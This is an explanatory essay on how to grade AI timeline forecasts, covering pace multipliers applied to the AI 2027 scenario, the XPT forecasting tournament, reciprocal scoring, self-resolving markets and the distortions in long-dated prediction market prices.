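In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027. That year begins 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start of this transition to December 2027. The table applies the same calculation to other pace multipliers.

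| Pace multiplier | The scenario's start of 2027 becomes | The scenario's end of 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The result depends on how the graders average the predictions. In February, the AI Futures Project grouped them into categories, such as revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group thought computing power was less important than what AI could do with it. Its method is reasonable and gives the scenario a lower score, but going from 58% to 84% moves the first date by eleven months.

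The rise between February and August comes partly from faster progress and partly from a change in which predictions were counted. In August the group dropped some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. One of them was that AI would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best actual score was 74.5%. That prediction had failed badly, but dropping it makes sense because by August it was of little use for estimating the current speed of progress. As a result, the 65% and the 70% to 90% are based on different sets of predictions.

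Graders also need to know exactly what the forecast was. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace that the forecasting group's original model implied for a central version of the scenario. But the group had published a graph containing an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. People who had relied on the graph were right to say that progress was slower than they had been told.

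AI's effect on the speed of AI research was harder to judge. After programmers in a METR trial took longer when they could use AI tools, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up that research in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the scenario.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario started at a speed-up of 1.2 times and predicted 1.4 times by the end of the year. The group later decides that the true figures were 1.05 at the start and 1.2 at the end. Measured from the scenario's starting point, AI made no progress, for a multiplier of zero. Measured from the corrected starting point, it gained 0.15 of the predicted 0.2, for a multiplier of 75%. Reality was behind the scenario in both cases, but a late start and a slow pace have different effects on later dates. If events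 run at full speed but eight months late, what the scenario predicted for the start of 2027 happens in September 2027. At a 60% pace, it happens in March 2028, and the delay keeps growing after that. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the idea of a pace fits the speed-up measure badly.

The conversion also assumes that the pace stays the same. Suppose progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace from April 2025 until the start of November 2026. The stage the scenario reaches at the start of 2027 would then arrive in August 2027 if that pace held, in mid-December if it fell to 50%, and in mid-March if it rose to 150%. In February, the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its converted dates from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

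By November the evidence pointed the other way. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Counted from April 2025, progress on this measure was about 1.25 times as fast as the scenario predicted, although the overall grade three months earlier had been below 1. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. An average over the previous year and a half was therefore a poor guide to the current speed.

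A pace multiplier can't describe events that diverge from the scenario. *AI 2027* had China's government bring the country's AI companies together in mid-2026. As far as the group could tell in August, this hadn't happened, and it may be delayed or may never happen. The scenario also gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the group estimated in February that the real lead was two months at most, a difference that a faster or slower pace wouldn't explain.

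### What a good record shows

Another approach is to trust the long-range forecasts of people whose short-range forecasts have been accurate. One purpose of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, was to test this. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100. Accuracy barely correlated with those estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

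So neither the participants who worry most about AI nor those who worry least can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. But the result leaves open whether good short-range forecasters are also better than others at long range. To test that, researchers would need to compare forecasters' short-range and long-range accuracy, and nobody will know the outcomes for 2100 for a long time.

Suppose the evidence best supports a 10% chance of some disaster by 2100. Three skilled forecasters say 8%, 10% and 12%, and three unskilled ones say 1%, 10% and 19%. Both groups average 10%, so skill has no correlation with how high the forecasts are, but the skilled forecasters are much closer to the right answer on average. To notice this before 2100, researchers would have to compare how widely each group's estimates vary.

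The tournament might also have missed a real correlation between skill and risk estimates. Its most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so much of the difference in individual scores may have been luck. If luck caused nine-tenths of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to a measured one of about 0.09. With 169 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large more than a fifth of the time. The sample of the general public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, so a study that included more people like them would have a better chance of finding a correlation.

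Skill at forecasting one subject may also not carry over to another, and the XPT's short-range questions covered topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't, as both groups expected, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust. An affirmation would be much stronger evidence, favoring the experts by 9 to 1.

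### Forecasting other forecasters

Some methods reward forecasts without waiting for the event. In reciprocal scoring, organizers ask one group to predict what another skilled group will forecast, and pay them according to how close they get. The second group tries to predict the first group's forecasts in return, and the two groups can't talk to each other. If everyone expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the obvious way to match their forecasts is to study it carefully too.

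Suppose the penalty is (*r* − *g*)², where *r* is a person's answer and *g* is the other group's median. The best answer is whatever the person expects *g* to be on average. This equals the person's own probability only if they expect the group to agree with them. If Jack thinks an event has a 40% chance but expects the group's median to be 10%, his best answer is 10%. That answer would hide his disagreement, which could be the most valuable information he had.

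The answer can also depend on which group forecasters are asked to predict. On the question about Bostrom and AGI, someone who predicted both groups perfectly would say 1% if the organizers scored them against the superforecasters and 9% if they scored them against the experts. Reciprocal scoring can reward people for thinking hard about a distant question, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

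A self-resolving market extends the idea to a long series of forecasters. Each one sees the earlier forecasts and can change the current probability. After each turn, a random draw decides whether the market closes, so nobody knows who will be last. When it closes, the organizers treat the last forecast as the answer and pay earlier forecasters for moving the probability toward it. With a 5% chance of closing after each turn, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.

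This method gives people a reason to be honest if they expect later forecasters to be honest, because the last forecaster will have seen the most evidence. But if the market opens at 50% and everyone expects the others to leave it there, they also earn the most by leaving it there. The method can produce a sensible forecast or an agreement that reflects no evidence, and we can't tell which from the payments alone.

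### Why ten-year prices mislead

An ordinary prediction market settles only when the event happens or the deadline passes. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens in time, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. On many sites the two prices add up to $1, because people can buy or cash in one of each for that amount. A "yes" price of 30 cents then seems to mean a 30% chance. That reading works well enough for next month's election, but over ten years traders also have to consider what else they could do with their money.

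Suppose Karen can earn 4% a year elsewhere. She thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, but enthusiasts have pushed the price of a "yes" contract up to 30 cents. A "no" contract costs 70 cents and, by her estimate, has a 95% chance of paying $1 at the end of the ten years. That is an average return of 3.1% a year, less than she can earn elsewhere. So although Karen is sure the "yes" price is six times too high, she has no reason to hold a bet against it until the deadline.

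The table shows when someone in her position would buy, ignoring fees and attitudes to risk. They wouldn't buy either contract if the price fell between the two in each pair.

| Years to deadline | 5% chance: buy "yes" below | 5% chance: buy "no" when "yes" is above | 60% chance: buy "yes" below | 60% chance: buy "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents | 58 cents | 62 cents |
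| 5 | 4.1 cents | 22 cents | 49 cents | 67 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 cents | 36 cents | 41 cents | 73 cents |
| 25 | 1.9 cents | 64 cents | 23 cents | 85 cents |

With one year left, a prediction market's price can't stray far from 5% before traders correct it. With 25 years left, it could stay at 60 cents. The distortion is worst for unlikely events, because betting against them ties up a lot of money for a small gain.

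Karen could still make money if the price fell soon. A drop from 30 cents to 10 within a year would raise her "no" contracts from 70 cents to 90, a gain of 29%. But she would be betting on what other traders will think next year, so the price would again depend on traders predicting one another.

A site can remove most of the distortion by paying Karen the same 4% on the money she has tied up, but she would still have to trust the site to exist in ten years. Winnings from bets on the most extreme AI forecasts would also be worth little to someone who is dead or already rich, and bets on interest rates have the same problem.
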